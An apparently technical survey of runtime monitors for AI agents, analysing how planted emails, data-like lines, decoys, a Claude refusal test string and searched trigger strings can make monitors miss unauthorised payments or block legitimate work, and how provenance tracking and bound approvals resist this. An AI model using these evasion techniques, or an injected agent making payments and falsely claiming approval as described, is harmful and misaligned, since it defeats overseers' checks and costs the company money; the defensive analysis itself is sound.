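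In an example attacked run, the office agent reads a planted email at step 2, makes five payments at steps 3 to 7, and sends files outside the company at steps 8 and 9. Nobody approves anything. The correct labels are `suspicious` at step 2, `pay` at steps 3 to 7 and `external` at steps 8 and 9, so the run violates both office rules.

One false `approved` label at step 3 or earlier hides both the payments and the outgoing files, so h is 1 for each rule and for the two rules together. If the attacker can't cause a false approval, hiding the payments takes five missed `pay` labels, and hiding the outgoing files takes either one missed `suspicious` label or two missed `external` labels. This raises h for the two rules together from 1 to 6.

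A false alarm can require just as few labeling errors. In the ordinary run in which the user approves and the agent pays at step 4, a is 1 for the payment rule, because either a missed `approved` at step 4 or a false `pay` at any earlier step is enough. For the sending rule, a is 2, because the run contains neither suspicious content nor an outgoing message, and the labeler would have to falsely report both before the approval. If the agent had sent a routine email to a customer at step 3, one false `suspicious` label would be enough.

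For longer rules, a program can find these numbers by recording the fewest label changes that lead to each possible state of the monitor. The payment rule needs only three states: waiting for an approval, satisfied and violated. At each step, the program tries every combination of labels and adds the number of incorrect labels to the count so far. The running time grows in proportion to the length of the trace, but doubles with each added proposition.

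A low h means that few labels have to be wrong, but making them wrong may still be hard. The count should include only labels that an outsider can affect. If `pay` comes from the recorded name of the tool, the labeler can't miss a payment, so an outsider who can't cause a false approval can't hide the payment violations at all. An attacker may need fewer than h emails, because a labeler that rereads the whole trace at each step, as TRAC's does, may repeat the same mistake about one email many times.

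### Limiting what one false approval covers

The payment rule is fragile because O has no time limit. A single `approved` label, correct or not, counts as approval for the rest of the session.

A company can narrow the rule in several ways. It can count only approvals from the last 24 hours, which gives G(`pay` → O[24h] `approved`). It can bind each approval to a payee x and an amount m, so that the rule becomes G(`pay`(x, m) → O `approved`(x, m)) for every x and m. It can also let each approval cover only one payment. Suppose the agent makes ten unapproved payments, two every Monday for five weeks, and the monitor runs throughout. The number of false approvals needed to hide them is:

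| What an approval covers | Same payee and amount every time | Ten different payees |
|---|---|---|
| Every later payment | 1 | 1 |
| Payments within 24 hours | 5 | 5 |
| Payments of that amount to that payee | 1 | 10 |
| Payments of that amount to that payee within 24 hours | 5 | 10 |
| One payment of that amount to that payee | 10 | 10 |

Binding and a time limit work well together because they fail in different cases. Binding alone does not stop an attacker who repeatedly collects the same sum from the agent, and a time limit gives no protection on the first day.

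Binding also removes a risk that involves no labeling error. Under the loose rule, a user who approves a supplier's invoice in the morning also authorizes a payment to a stranger that afternoon. The monitor labels both steps correctly and reports no violation, because the rule permits the payment. With binding, the approval doesn't cover the stranger's account. Binding helps less against a forged approval, because the attacker can name any account and amount in it.

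This also causes more interruptions and creates more ways to miss a real approval. A user who replies "yes, go ahead" hasn't named the payee or the amount, so the labeler has to work out what the agent had asked. If the labeler gets this wrong, it withholds a permitting label and blocks a legitimate payment.

### When any label may be wrong

The strongest guarantee would be a verdict that stays correct however the labels have been altered. *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021) studies when this is possible. The paper focuses on accidents, such as data from a Mars rover arriving out of order, but its results apply equally to an attacker because they cover every alteration of a given type, regardless of its probability.

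They model the monitor's input as a trace that the channel may have changed. The channel can lose a step, repeat a step, swap two neighboring steps, or corrupt a step by replacing its labels with any other set. A rule is immune to a type of change if the monitor always reaches the same verdict on the original and the changed trace. A verdict is trustworthy if, whenever the monitor reaches it on the changed trace, it would also have reached it on the original.

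The second definition is useful when steps can be lost. F(`approved`) is then not immune, because the only approval may be lost, but its "satisfied" verdict is trustworthy, because losing steps cannot create an approval. The absence rule's "violated" verdict is trustworthy for the same reason. Neither verdict of the payment rule is trustworthy, because losing an approval can create a violation, and losing an unapproved payment that came before the approval can hide one.

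Corruption is much worse, because if a rule can produce more than one verdict, none of its verdicts is trustworthy when steps may be corrupted. The proof takes two traces of equal length, one with a given verdict and one without it, and changes the second into the first one step at a time. One of these changes must make the verdict appear, so there is a trace with the verdict and a trace without it that differ by a single corrupted step.

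*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) proves a version of this theorem in EDMon, a logic with operators for what the monitor has received, what it can conclude from that, and how the channel may have altered it. A rule is immune to corruption only if its verdict is the same for every possible finite trace. The response rule is immune because its verdict is always "undecided" until the session ends, but this also makes it useless to a monitor that has to act during the run. The paper also corrects some statements in the 2021 article, including two claimed equivalences that hold in only one direction, but the result on corruption stands.

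Both groups show that a rule immune to one change of a given type is immune to any number of them. So if a rule is not immune, one change is enough to flip the verdict on at least one run, but other runs may need many. Hiding the payments in the attacked office run took five changes when false approvals were impossible. Immunity is therefore a pass-or-fail test of a rule, and h is more useful for comparing rules that fail it.

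A monitor can still give guarantees if the number of corrupted steps is limited. Ferguson and colleagues prove that if at most l steps are corrupt and the monitor records an event at k + l steps, the event really happened at k or more of them. No weaker test guarantees this. If a company believes an attacker can corrupt at most two steps, its monitor must record `approved` at three steps before a payment to be sure of one real approval. The theorem also covers events that the monitor misses. If the agent is allowed at most ten payments and up to two steps could be corrupt, the monitor should stop it after eight observed payments.

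The weak point is the limit on corrupted steps. A limit of two may be fair for a noisy radio link, but an attacker could exceed it, because an email that misleads a labeler once may mislead it every time, and the attacker can send more emails.

A second source of information can help more than a higher count. Ferguson and colleagues consider a monitor with two channels, one that may swap a single pair of neighboring steps and one that may corrupt a single step. If both channels report the same sequence of mutually exclusive readings, every reading except the last is guaranteed to be correct. Neither channel alone gives this guarantee, and the theorem covers only one error per channel. For the office agent, the second source might be the bank's payment log, which may arrive late but which an outsider can't edit.

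Describing the attacker more precisely also helps. Corruption allows any label to change at any step, including labels that come from typed fields or the user's own messages. Kauffman and colleagues suggest that practitioners define narrower types of change based on what they know about the system. For example, the monotonicity lemma implies that if an outsider can only add permitting labels and remove restricting ones, a "violated" verdict is trustworthy, because the correct labels could only make the rule harder to satisfy. If the outsider can only plant decoys, which add restricting labels, a "satisfied" verdict is trustworthy instead.

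### Monitors that keep labels uncertain

So far the labeler has had to output yes or no at each step. A monitor could instead record a label as unknown. Bollig's *Runtime Verification* (2026) explains that a monitor sees only a finite part of a run and often only some of its events, so "undecided" is already a normal verdict. Uncertain labels are another reason for a monitor to return it.

*Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) describes a monitor that keeps an unknown input as a symbol and calculates with it. In one example, the monitor checks that the last three readings of a processor's load add up to at most 15. The first reading is missing but known to lie between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. At the fourth reading, a monitor that updates its running total using only the range gets a total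 between 12 and 20, so it can't decide whether the limit has been exceeded. The symbolic monitor has the first reading in its running total as a symbol, which cancels out when that reading is subtracted. It gets a total of exactly 16 and reports a violation.

The same method works on the payment rule. Suppose the labeler can't tell whether the email at step 2 contains an approval, and the monitor writes u for the answer. Progression then leaves u ∨ φ, where φ is the original rule. If the user clearly approves before any payment, the formula becomes True and u no longer matters. If the agent pays first, φ becomes False and only u remains, so the verdict is undecided until someone determines whether the email contained an approval.

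Assumptions can settle the value of u. If the company states that approvals come only in the user's own messages, an email can't contain one, so u is False and the monitor reports a violation when the agent pays. That verdict may be wrong if the assumption is false.

For rules in which no label is both permitting and restricting, the lemma gives a method that needs less computation. It runs two ordinary monitors. The first makes the rule as hard as possible to satisfy by treating every uncertain permitting label as absent and every uncertain restricting label as present. The second does the opposite. Whatever the uncertain labels are, the rule is satisfied if the first monitor outputs "satisfied" and violated if the second outputs "violated". Otherwise the verdict is undecided. The symbolic method can settle some of these undecided cases when assumptions link the uncertain labels.

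The memory needed to carry symbols depends on the rule. Kallwies and colleagues show that a fixed amount is enough for rules that use only yes-or-no values and for rules that use only linear arithmetic. When a rule combines the two, keeping full precision can require memory that grows with the trace. This could happen with a rule that mixes approvals with running totals of payments.

An undecided verdict does more harm when the agent is about to pay, because the monitor still has to allow or block the call. If the monitor fails open and allows the payment, an attacker only needs an email ambiguous enough to make the labeler unsure, rather than one that produces a false `approved`. If it fails closed and blocks the payment, an outsider can use the same ambiguous email to hold up legitimate work. Causing doubt is probably easier than causing a specific error, so a monitor that abstains often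 may be easier to attack than one that guesses.

### Confidence that an attacker can raise

An obvious refinement is to record how sure the labeler is. Herd, Kelly and Stolle (2026), in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, replace each yes-or-no label with an opinion made up of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. A separate base rate records how likely the proposition is without evidence. From r observations in favor and s against, the opinion is

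b = r ÷ (r + s + W), d = s ÷ (r + s + W), u = W ÷ (r + s + W)

where W is usually 2. The temporal operators combine opinions from successive steps, and thresholds turn the result into a verdict. High uncertainty can block both "satisfied" and "violated", which avoids a hasty decision on thin evidence.

This design suits a robot whose camera is sometimes obscured by fog, because nobody chooses the errors that fog causes. An attacker, however, can supply the evidence. Suppose the monitor accepts F(`approved`) once belief reaches 0.75 and uncertainty falls to 0.25, and each email that appears to report an approval counts as one observation in favor. One such email gives a belief of only 0.33. Six give exactly 0.75 and 0.25, and the monitor accepts an approval that never happened. An attacker can also lower belief in `suspicious`. If six observations have raised it to 0.75, six reassuring ones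 reduce it to 0.43.

The method of combining opinions affects how well this works. Adding up the evidence, as in the example, assumes that the observations are independent, but six emails from one sender aren't independent. Averaging is designed for dependent evidence, so six identical opinions count no more than one. The attacker then needs a single email that convinces the labeler. Herd and colleagues deliberately recommend no default method and leave the choice to whoever writes the rule.

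*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) presents a monitor that always gives a true-or-false verdict with a confidence level. The method assumes that the system is an unknown finite-state Markov chain, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and never changes. It also treats each proposition as a fixed set of states, which makes labels correct by definition, so the confidence level does not account for labeling errors. An attacker who changes tactics in response to the monitor can break the first assumption, and one who misleads the labeler breaks the second.

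A 95 percent confidence threshold for assigning `approved` will reduce the number of attack emails that succeed. But the labeler computes its confidence score from text the attacker wrote, so an attacker who can search for wording that produces a false label can also search for wording that produces a high score. The score is much harder to manipulate when it depends on the provenance of the approval. If the labeler gives no weight to approvals outside the user's own messages, no wording in an email can raise the score.

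## Planted text that makes a forbidden action look permitted

If a payment goes to an account the company already deals with, a monitor can let it through without asking the user. This avoids many interruptions, but the trace then has to show which accounts those are. Kekatos and colleagues tested what happens when an outsider can write part of the trace. They ran the same labeler on the same runs, first as recorded and then with a single planted line, so the results directly show how much of its ordinary accuracy the labeler keeps under attack.

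### Ordinary accuracy on recorded runs

Kekatos and colleagues used recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC rather than running an agent themselves. They turned each run into a list of labeled events and replayed the lists through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal rules that can refer to data values and time limits. They then compared MonPoly's verdicts with the benchmarks' records of which attacks had succeeded. Most of their AgentDojo results come from an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Of that agent's runs, 6,680 contained an attack and 123 did not. The attack succeeded in 1,931 runs.

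The first rules were generic and required approval before any risky type of action, such as deleting things, moving money or sending data out. The labeler sorted tools into these types by keywords in their names. On 54 tool names that the researchers had classified by hand, 27 of its 30 labels were correct (a precision of 0.90), and it found 27 of the 32 labels it should have assigned (a recall of 0.84).

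At least one rule fired on 70.1 percent of the successful attacks and on 29.3 percent of the runs without an attack. Temporal logic contributed little to either figure because AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals. The rule "no payment before approval" therefore amounts to "no payment", and the monitor flags both legitimate and fraudulent transfers. The alarms on harmless runs are technically correct, since nobody approved anything, but a company that blocked actions based on these alarms would stop a lot of ordinary work.

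On STAC, the rules caught the harmful last step in 347 of the 483 attacks. MonPoly and three other monitoring programs flagged the same 347, which is good evidence that they apply the rules correctly. Their agreement isn't evidence that the labels are right, because all four programs used the same labels.

An early mistake in the labeler shows how many attacks false approvals can hide, even when no attacker causes them. The keywords for approvals included "ack", which was meant to catch tools for acknowledging a request. It also matched the end of "slack" in the names of two tools that manage the members of a Slack workspace. Each of the 595 calls to these tools counted as an approval and stopped every later rule in its run from firing. When the researchers fixed this, detection in AgentDojo's Slack environment rose from 40.3 to 63.9 percent. The error caused missed attacks instead of false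 alarms because `approved` is a permitting label.

### The known-payee rule

To reduce the alarms on harmless runs, Kekatos and colleagues wrote a payment rule that depends on who gets the money:

G(`pay`(x) → O `known`(x)), for every account x

The label `known`(x) means that account x has appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. The labeler finds these accounts by matching a fixed pattern against text in the trace. This distinguishes the two banking runs described earlier, because the attacker's account appears only in the text of an email, where it doesn't fit the pattern.

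On the banking runs, this cut the share of harmless runs that raised an alarm from 44 to 24 percent (11 to 6 of 25). Detection of successful attacks fell by less, from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. A similar rule for AgentDojo's office environment, which allowed email only to known contacts, cut alarms from 15.2 to 10.9 percent of harmless runs and lowered detection from 42.5 to 39.2 percent.

Because 25 harmless runs is a very small sample, the researchers pooled the harmless banking runs of all the models in AgentDojo's records. Across these 700 runs, the new rule removed 75 alarms. It couldn't add any, because it fires only where the generic payment rule would also have fired.

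This monitor's apparent improvement comes entirely from `known`, a permitting label that the labeler gets from text that outsiders help to write.

### One planted line

The researchers next took every successful attack that the new rules had flagged and added one line, naming the attacker's account or address, to the material the agent had read. They tried four framings of this line. Two looked enough like account or directory data to match the labeler's pattern, and two didn't. They then checked the rules again:

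| Environment | Flagged attacks | Verdicts reversed by either data-like framing | Verdicts reversed by the other framings | Detection before and after the data-like line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 403 | 379 (94.0%) | 0 | 70.0% → 4.2% |
| Office | 203 | 201 (99.0%) | 0 | 39.2% → 0.4% |

The last column, calculated from the counts, shows detection as a share of all successful attacks. One line made both rules nearly useless.

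The attack needed only one false label per run, because the O in the rule kept that label in force until the payment. It took no repeated attempts and deceived no language model. The failure of two framings is little reassurance, because the attacker chooses the framing. In banking, an attacker who knows which framings work succeeds 94 percent of the time, while one who uses either of the others never succeeds. A test that picked one of the four framings at random would report a reversal rate of 47 percent, which is not the actual risk from either attacker.

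These percentages differ slightly from error rates under attack as defined above. The researchers added the line after the agent had finished its run, so the agent never read it. In a live attack, the line might make the agent suspicious or make the payment look more routine. The researchers also knew exactly what the labeler was looking for. An outsider might have to guess, but could try all four framings with only four emails.

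Accepting known payees and contacts only from tool results does not stop this attack. An injection reaches the agent as a tool result, so a rule that accepts any tool result also accepts the attacker's text. The office rule already had this restriction, and the planted line still reversed 99 percent of its verdicts.

### Tying a known payee to a lookup

The repair that worked is narrower. A value counts as known only if it came in the answer to a lookup that the agent issued:

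1. The agent issues a lookup, such as a request for the transaction history, and the monitor records that the lookup is waiting for an answer.
2. When text arrives in the form of a tool result, the monitor checks whether it answers that lookup.
3. If it does, the labeler assigns `known` to the accounts in it. If it answers no lookup, the labeler ignores any accounts it contains.
4. When the agent tries to pay, the monitor applies the same rule as before.

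The planted line no longer produces a label because it isn't a response to anything the agent requested. Kekatos and colleagues retested all four framings on the repaired labeler, and the number of reversed verdicts fell to zero in both environments. Detection stayed at 403 of 576 successful attacks in banking and 203 of 518 in the office environment. False alarms also stayed at 6 of 25 and 5 of 46 harmless runs, respectively.

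On the recorded runs, the original labeler and the repaired one have the same detection and false-alarm rates. A developer choosing between them on this benchmark would have no reason to prefer the repaired one and might well ship the original, which is simpler. Collecting more runs of the same kind probably wouldn't help the developer choose.

The benchmark contains many attacks, including 576 successful ones in the banking runs alone, but the attackers were trying to mislead an agent. They had no reason to plant evidence for a monitor that nobody had built yet. The two labelers differ only when somebody attacks the labeler itself, and then the figures are 94 percent for one and zero for the other.

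### What the repair leaves open

The zero applies to one family of attacks, replayed offline. Kekatos and colleagues say the repair gives no protection if an attacker can forge a matching lookup or compromise the tool that answers it. They also didn't test how an agent behaves after a monitor blocks it, and a hijacked agent might try another way to make the same payment.

A company copying the repair would have to decide which calls count as lookups. Outside text usually reaches the office agent through a genuine call that reads the inbox. If that call counted, a line planted in an email would again look like the result of a lookup. Only calls to the company's own records should count, and perhaps not everything in those records. A transaction history also lists people who have paid the company, and anyone can get on that list by sending a payment. It would be safer to treat an account as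 known only if the company has paid it before.

The agent can also write to the records it later consults. If an injection leads it to save a stranger as a contact and then look up that contact, the lookup really happens and returns a real record. Kekatos and colleagues propose also requiring that a trusted contact existed before the session began, which would prevent this. They combine this requirement with approvals bound to a payee and amount, and with explicit confirmation of any new payee.

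They couldn't test these three conditions because the recorded runs lack the necessary information, so they list twelve fields that a benchmark should record for every event. These include a timestamp, a session identifier, an approval identifier and a "trust domain", which shows whether the data came from, say, the company's own systems or the outside world. None of the benchmarks they examined records any of these four.

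### Keeping outside text away from the labeler

The repaired labeler still reads tool outputs, though more selectively. A stricter option is to hide tool outputs from the labeler. Anthropic does this in Claude Code, its coding agent. On March 24, 2026, the company introduced auto mode, in which a second language model, the classifier, approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). By late 2026, most sessions started in auto mode by default. Deciding whether the user authorized an action is much the same job as assigning `approved`, although the classifier isn't a temporal monitor.

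Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers. The first scans each tool output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an injection. The second, the classifier, makes a quick yes-or-no decision about an action and reasons at length only if the quick check flags it. The software gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes tool outputs and the agent's own messages.

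Anthropic removes the tool outputs because they can contain hostile text and the classifier rarely needs them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the user's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to do it. The classifier doesn't receive the file, but the call alone is enough to show that the user didn't ask for this. Anthropic also removes the agent's messages, because an agent that has gone wrong could write that the user had already approved the action, which might mislead the classifier.

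Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. When it could read everything, it did worse on a set of actions in which the agent had overstepped the user's wishes. Limiting it to the tool calls led it to miss the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly requested.

A labeler that reads the whole trace computes its label from the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the text that outsiders wrote. A restricted labeler uses only the messages and the calls, so if those stay the same, nothing an outsider writes can change its label. This follows from the design, so nobody has to estimate it from a benchmark. It rules out the attack that Kekatos and colleagues tested, where the agent's calls stayed the same and only the surrounding text changed.

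Google built a similar component for the agent in its Chrome browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a model that can veto each action the agent proposes. It receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. Parker concedes that the model has less context than the agent, but its job is simpler.

By contrast, the reviewing model in OpenAI's coding agent Codex sees relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They don't say whether text in tool outputs was responsible, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic's choice is better. But a company using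 a reviewer that sees tool outputs has to measure how well the model resists persuasion through them, whereas Anthropic's restricted design removes that route.

### What a restricted labeler can't check

The two banking runs show a drawback of this design. Their calls differ only in the account number, so if the user asked the agent to pay the supplier's invoice without giving an account, a labeler that sees only the request and the calls can't tell the runs apart. The transaction history would settle the matter, but it is in a tool output. Anthropic acknowledges that if the agent acts on a job whose identifier the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the identifier in a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to injections.

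A company can recover some of the lost context without showing the labeler any outside text. The monitor's own software can look up a fact and pass on only the answer, such as "the company has paid this account before". Agent-C does something like this when it queries the shop's own records about an order. Anthropic took a similar approach after testers at Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked its classifier. It strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work, which an outsider can't change by writing a persuasive web page.

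Outside text could still reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier also include the contents of a project instruction file, and developers can add notes to tool results for the classifier to read. If a developer copied part of a web page into such a note, the classifier would read that text. The same could happen if the user pasted an email into a message or downloaded the project, including its instruction file, from a stranger.

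Even when some text is hidden, the labeler can misinterpret the rest. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's own words as approval, with no attacker involved. The current version therefore interprets approvals narrowly. Anthropic says that permission to "force-push" (overwrite shared code history) has no effect unless the user also names the branch, and that an approval normally covers one action.

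### The arguments the agent was led to write

An outsider can still influence a restricted labeler through c, because the agent reads z before it decides what to do. According to Anthropic, the planted text must get past the scan of tool outputs and then steer the agent into a call that the classifier labels as both safe and in line with the user's wishes.

Disguising a harmful tool call is harder than planting a line of text, because the same arguments have to do the harm and look innocent. An attacker can surround an account number in an email with a reassuring story, but to receive the money, the attacker needs their own account number in the payment call's account field, which has no room for an explanation.

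Other arguments leave plenty of room for planted text. An email body can contain whatever the agent was led to write, and a shell command or script can be long and hard to read. An attacker who gets the agent to write a long argument therefore regains some of the influence over the labeler that restricting its input had removed. For the office agent, a labeler that reads only the tool name, payee and amount of a payment is much less exposed than one that also reads outgoing messages.

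### Carrying provenance along with the data

A monitor can record which values came from outside text instead of hiding that text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) summarizes the usual rule that anything derived partly from untrusted data is itself untrusted. *SPA* (2026) applies the rule to text that a language model has processed, so a summary of a low-trust email is also low-trust. Without this rule, the monitor could treat an attacker's account number as trusted once it appeared in a summary.

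The rule is too strict when applied to whole tool calls. For example, a user may ask the agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to a colleague. The page should determine the body of the email but not its recipient. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a monitor that makes this distinction. Each argument has a role, such as "target" for a payee or recipient and "content" for the body of a message, and each role requires a minimum level of trust. When the agent combines values, PACT gives the result the lowest trust level among them and records all their sources.

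When Fan and colleagues switched off the part of PACT that tracks sources from one step to the next, PACT still allowed all the harmless work, but its security score fell from 100 to 80 percent. As with the known-payee rule, a test on harmless tasks alone would have shown no difference.

The difficulty is determining each value's provenance correctly. A value is easy to trace when the agent copies it exactly, but reformatting it may break the visible link to its source. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a monitor that records whether each argument was copied, derived from something else or newly generated. *AGATE* (2026) reports that provenance checks that compare content have problems with both rewritten parameters and legitimate reuse of content.

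To identify a value's provenance, PACT tries exact matching first, then rules of thumb, then a language model for what remains unclear. On 20 real tools, this combination was correct only 77.4 percent of the time. Provenance labels can therefore be wrong, and an attacker may be able to influence those that a language model infers from text. Fan and colleagues say that attacks exploiting labeling mistakes fall outside PACT's guarantee. Where possible, the software that runs the tools should record each value's source when the value arrives, so that no labeler has to infer it later.

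### Typed fields, bound approvals and trust domains

The office company could combine typed fields, approvals bound to one payment and trust-domain fields. Each puts something different out of an outsider's reach:

| Evidence | What it puts out of an outsider's reach | What an outsider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Typed fields | hiding a payment from the labeler with clever wording | get the agent to enter the wrong payee |
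| Bound approval | using one approval for a different payment, or using it twice | mislead the person who approves |
| Trust-domain field | making an email pass for company data by its format | corrupt a trusted source, or put harmful text in a field that may hold outside content |

Bound approvals have a precedent in banking. *Approve What, Exactly?* cites European payment rules under which a customer's confirmation code is valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a comparable system for agents, in which a separate computer shows the user the exact call and then runs only that call. They tested attacks that changed a call after approval, reused an approval or extended a standing permission to someone new. These attacks always succeeded when an approval covered a whole session but never against the bound version, at least with a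 simulated user who reads the main fields of each request.

Binding doesn't help if the user misunderstands what they are approving, so the source of the description also matters. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models to act as approvers. The models refused 30 percent of the attacks when they read the agent's own description of an action. When they read a description that trusted software had built from the call itself, they refused 98 percent of the attacks, but also 16 percent of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

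In this experiment, adding the agent's explanation made almost no difference once the models had the trusted description. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's messages. But the result is an average over explanations that the researchers wrote in advance and didn't keep revising until an approver gave in. A persistent attacker might do better, so leaving the explanation out is safer if the approver can decide without it.

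Typed fields alone would not stop the transfer in the attacked banking run, but a trust-domain check would, because the account number came from an email. The same check would block the first payment to a genuine new supplier, whose account number may also appear only in an invoice. The company has to ask a user to approve that payment, and a bound approval limits the answer to one account and one amount. The approval doesn't verify that the account belongs to the supplier, so the user should check by some route other than the email, such as calling a phone number already on file.

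## Planted decoys that raise false alarms and stall the agent

A decoy is planted content meant to make a monitor raise an alarm when no harmful action is under way. An outsider who can't get a fraudulent payment past the monitor may still be able to use a decoy to stop legitimate payments. The decoy can work even if the agent ignores it, because only the labeler has to react. A competitor might plant one to make the company miss a deadline, or an attacker might plant one to make employees stop trusting the monitor before a real attack.

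### Four ways to stall the office agent

Suppose an employee asks the office agent to send a customer a quote and pay a supplier's invoice, and the inbox contains a decoy.

One false restricting label is enough to block an action. A sending rule without memory, such as G((`external` ∧ `suspicious`) → `approved`), forbids unapproved sending only in the step where the agent receives suspicious content. If the decoy arrives at step 2 and the labeler assigns `suspicious`, the monitor blocks the agent from sending the quotation at that step. The agent can send it at step 3, so the decoy delays it by one step.

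The company's real rule contains O `suspicious`, which becomes true at the first `suspicious` label and stays true for the rest of the session. The monitor therefore blocks the quotation at step 3 and every later outgoing message until the user approves. The condition stays true because an injection can influence an agent many steps after the agent reads it, but this also means that one wrong label can block messages for the rest of the session.

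A decoy can also suppress a permitting label. Suppose that under the response rule G(`invoice` → F `paid`), the agent pays the supplier and the bank confirms it, but a planted email disputing the payment leads the labeler to withhold `paid`, so the obligation stays open. If the company doesn't let the agent finish with open obligations, the agent is stuck on an invoice it has already settled, and it might pay twice if it tries to clear the obligation. The payment rule has a similar weakness. An outsider can't edit the user's "yes", but a labeler that rereads the whole trace might take a later email as withdrawing it.

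Finally, the labeler may not answer in time. The payment is held up while the labeler works through a planted attachment, even though no label is wrong. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that planted text made guardrails built on language models use 13 to 63 times as many tokens, the word fragments these models read and write.

### A page that quotes an injection as a warning

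Suppose the agent opens a security firm's web page that quotes a known injection to warn readers about it, and the labeler assigns `suspicious`. Whether this is an error depends on what the label means. The company defined it as "the agent receives suspicious content", which doesn't settle the matter. Three sharper definitions give different answers:

| `suspicious` means | The label on the warning page is |
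|---|---|
| the content includes the text of an injection | correct |
| somebody planted the content to change what the agent does | a false positive |
| the agent has begun to follow the content | a false positive, unless the agent took the quotation for an instruction |

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, distinguish between an injection being present and an injection steering the agent. They ran 2,000 attacks against each of two downloadable models and counted an attack as successful only if the model's answer materially followed the planted instruction. Quoting the instruction or warning the user about it did not count.

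They then tested five detectors that look at a model's internal activity. For each one, they calculated the probability that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the Qwen model, a detector trained to recognize injections scored 0.90 on attacks that failed and 0.64 on attacks that worked. Another detector, which measures whether the model's attention has shifted away from the user's task, scored 0.69 on failed attacks and 0.95 on successful ones. The Gemma model showed the same pattern.

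A decoy can probably set off a detector that looks for the presence of an attack more easily than one that looks for steering, because the sender only has to write something that resembles an attack and doesn't have to overcome the agent's own resistance. But a company that rents its model usually can't switch to the attention-based detector of steering, which needs access to the model's internals. Gupta and Tembey strengthened their attacks to steer the models and never used the detectors' scores, so their results don't show how well either kind of detector would resist someone trying to trigger it.

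The company could instead keep the broad definition of `suspicious` but block only calls whose recipient or payee came from suspicious text. If the user asked for the quotation and the customer's address came from the company's own contact list, the message would go through, because neither the request nor the address came from the warning page. A decoy would then stall only actions that take their recipient or payee from it.

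Operators of network intrusion detectors had a similar dispute. Martin Roesch, who wrote the detector Snort, distinguished "real" false positives, where the detector made a mistake, from alerts where it worked correctly but needed more information to judge the event. Berry (2003) partly agreed in a mailing list reply, but saw a deeper problem in the belief that a single network packet could show that someone had taken over a machine. This is a good argument for monitors that look at sequences of events. The warning page alone is little reason to act, but a later payment to an account named on it is enough reason to block.

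### A test string that made Claude refuse

A decoy can stall an agent even when the detector makes no mistake. Anthropic published a test string that made its model Claude stop with a refusal, so developers could check how their software handles refusals. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that anyone who could get the string into a document, a support ticket or a tool's output could trigger the refusal too.

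The refusal also persisted. Software built on a language model commonly sends the earlier conversation with each new request, so every request included the string again. Claude kept refusing until someone removed the entry containing the string or started a new conversation. The conversation history acted as a latch, even though the code contained no explicit one. Anthropic had fixed the behavior by May 2026, and the string no longer causes refusals.

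At least one person used the string deliberately. The blogger Aphyr, annoyed by machine-written spam, added it to every page of a personal site, and Claude then paused a chat in which someone asked about one of the pages. Aphyr wasn't targeting any particular company, but an agent that opened the site during ordinary research could still have stalled.

The string almost never appears in ordinary text, so a benchmark of ordinary documents would have shown a false-alarm rate of practically zero. Someone who knew the string and where to put it could trigger a false alarm close to 100 percent of the time.

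### Searching for text that triggers a safeguard

Most detectors have no published trigger, but an attacker may be able to find one. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025; first released in 2024) describes a denial-of-service attack that exploits safeguards' false positives. An automated search produced strings of about 30 characters that didn't look harmful. When the researchers added such a string to harmless requests, including math and programming questions, the safeguard model Llama Guard 3 rejected more than 97 percent of them.

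The attacker in this test had more access than the outsider who writes to the office agent. The search used the safeguard's internal parameters, which are public for this model, and the attacker also needed a way to alter the template that wraps each user's requests. The safeguards are also old. The weakness could still carry over to a labeler that assigns one label to everything it reads at a step, because it would read an outsider's email together with the user's legitimate request.

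### False-alarm floods against intrusion detectors

Attacks of this kind on hand-written detection rules are much older. In *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) built a tool that produced network packets matching almost all of Snort's attack signatures, several hundred in total. The packets looked like attacks to the detector even when no attack was under way.

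Patton and colleagues worried more about how attackers could use false alarms than about the noise itself. An attacker could hide a real intrusion among hundreds of false alarms, or forge the packets' source so that an innocent party appeared responsible. They also described "target conditioning", in which an attacker repeats one kind of harmless alarm until the administrator filters it out, then uses that activity for a real attack. Enough false alarms could also discredit the detector's records as evidence, which would matter to a company that relies on its monitor's logs after an incident.

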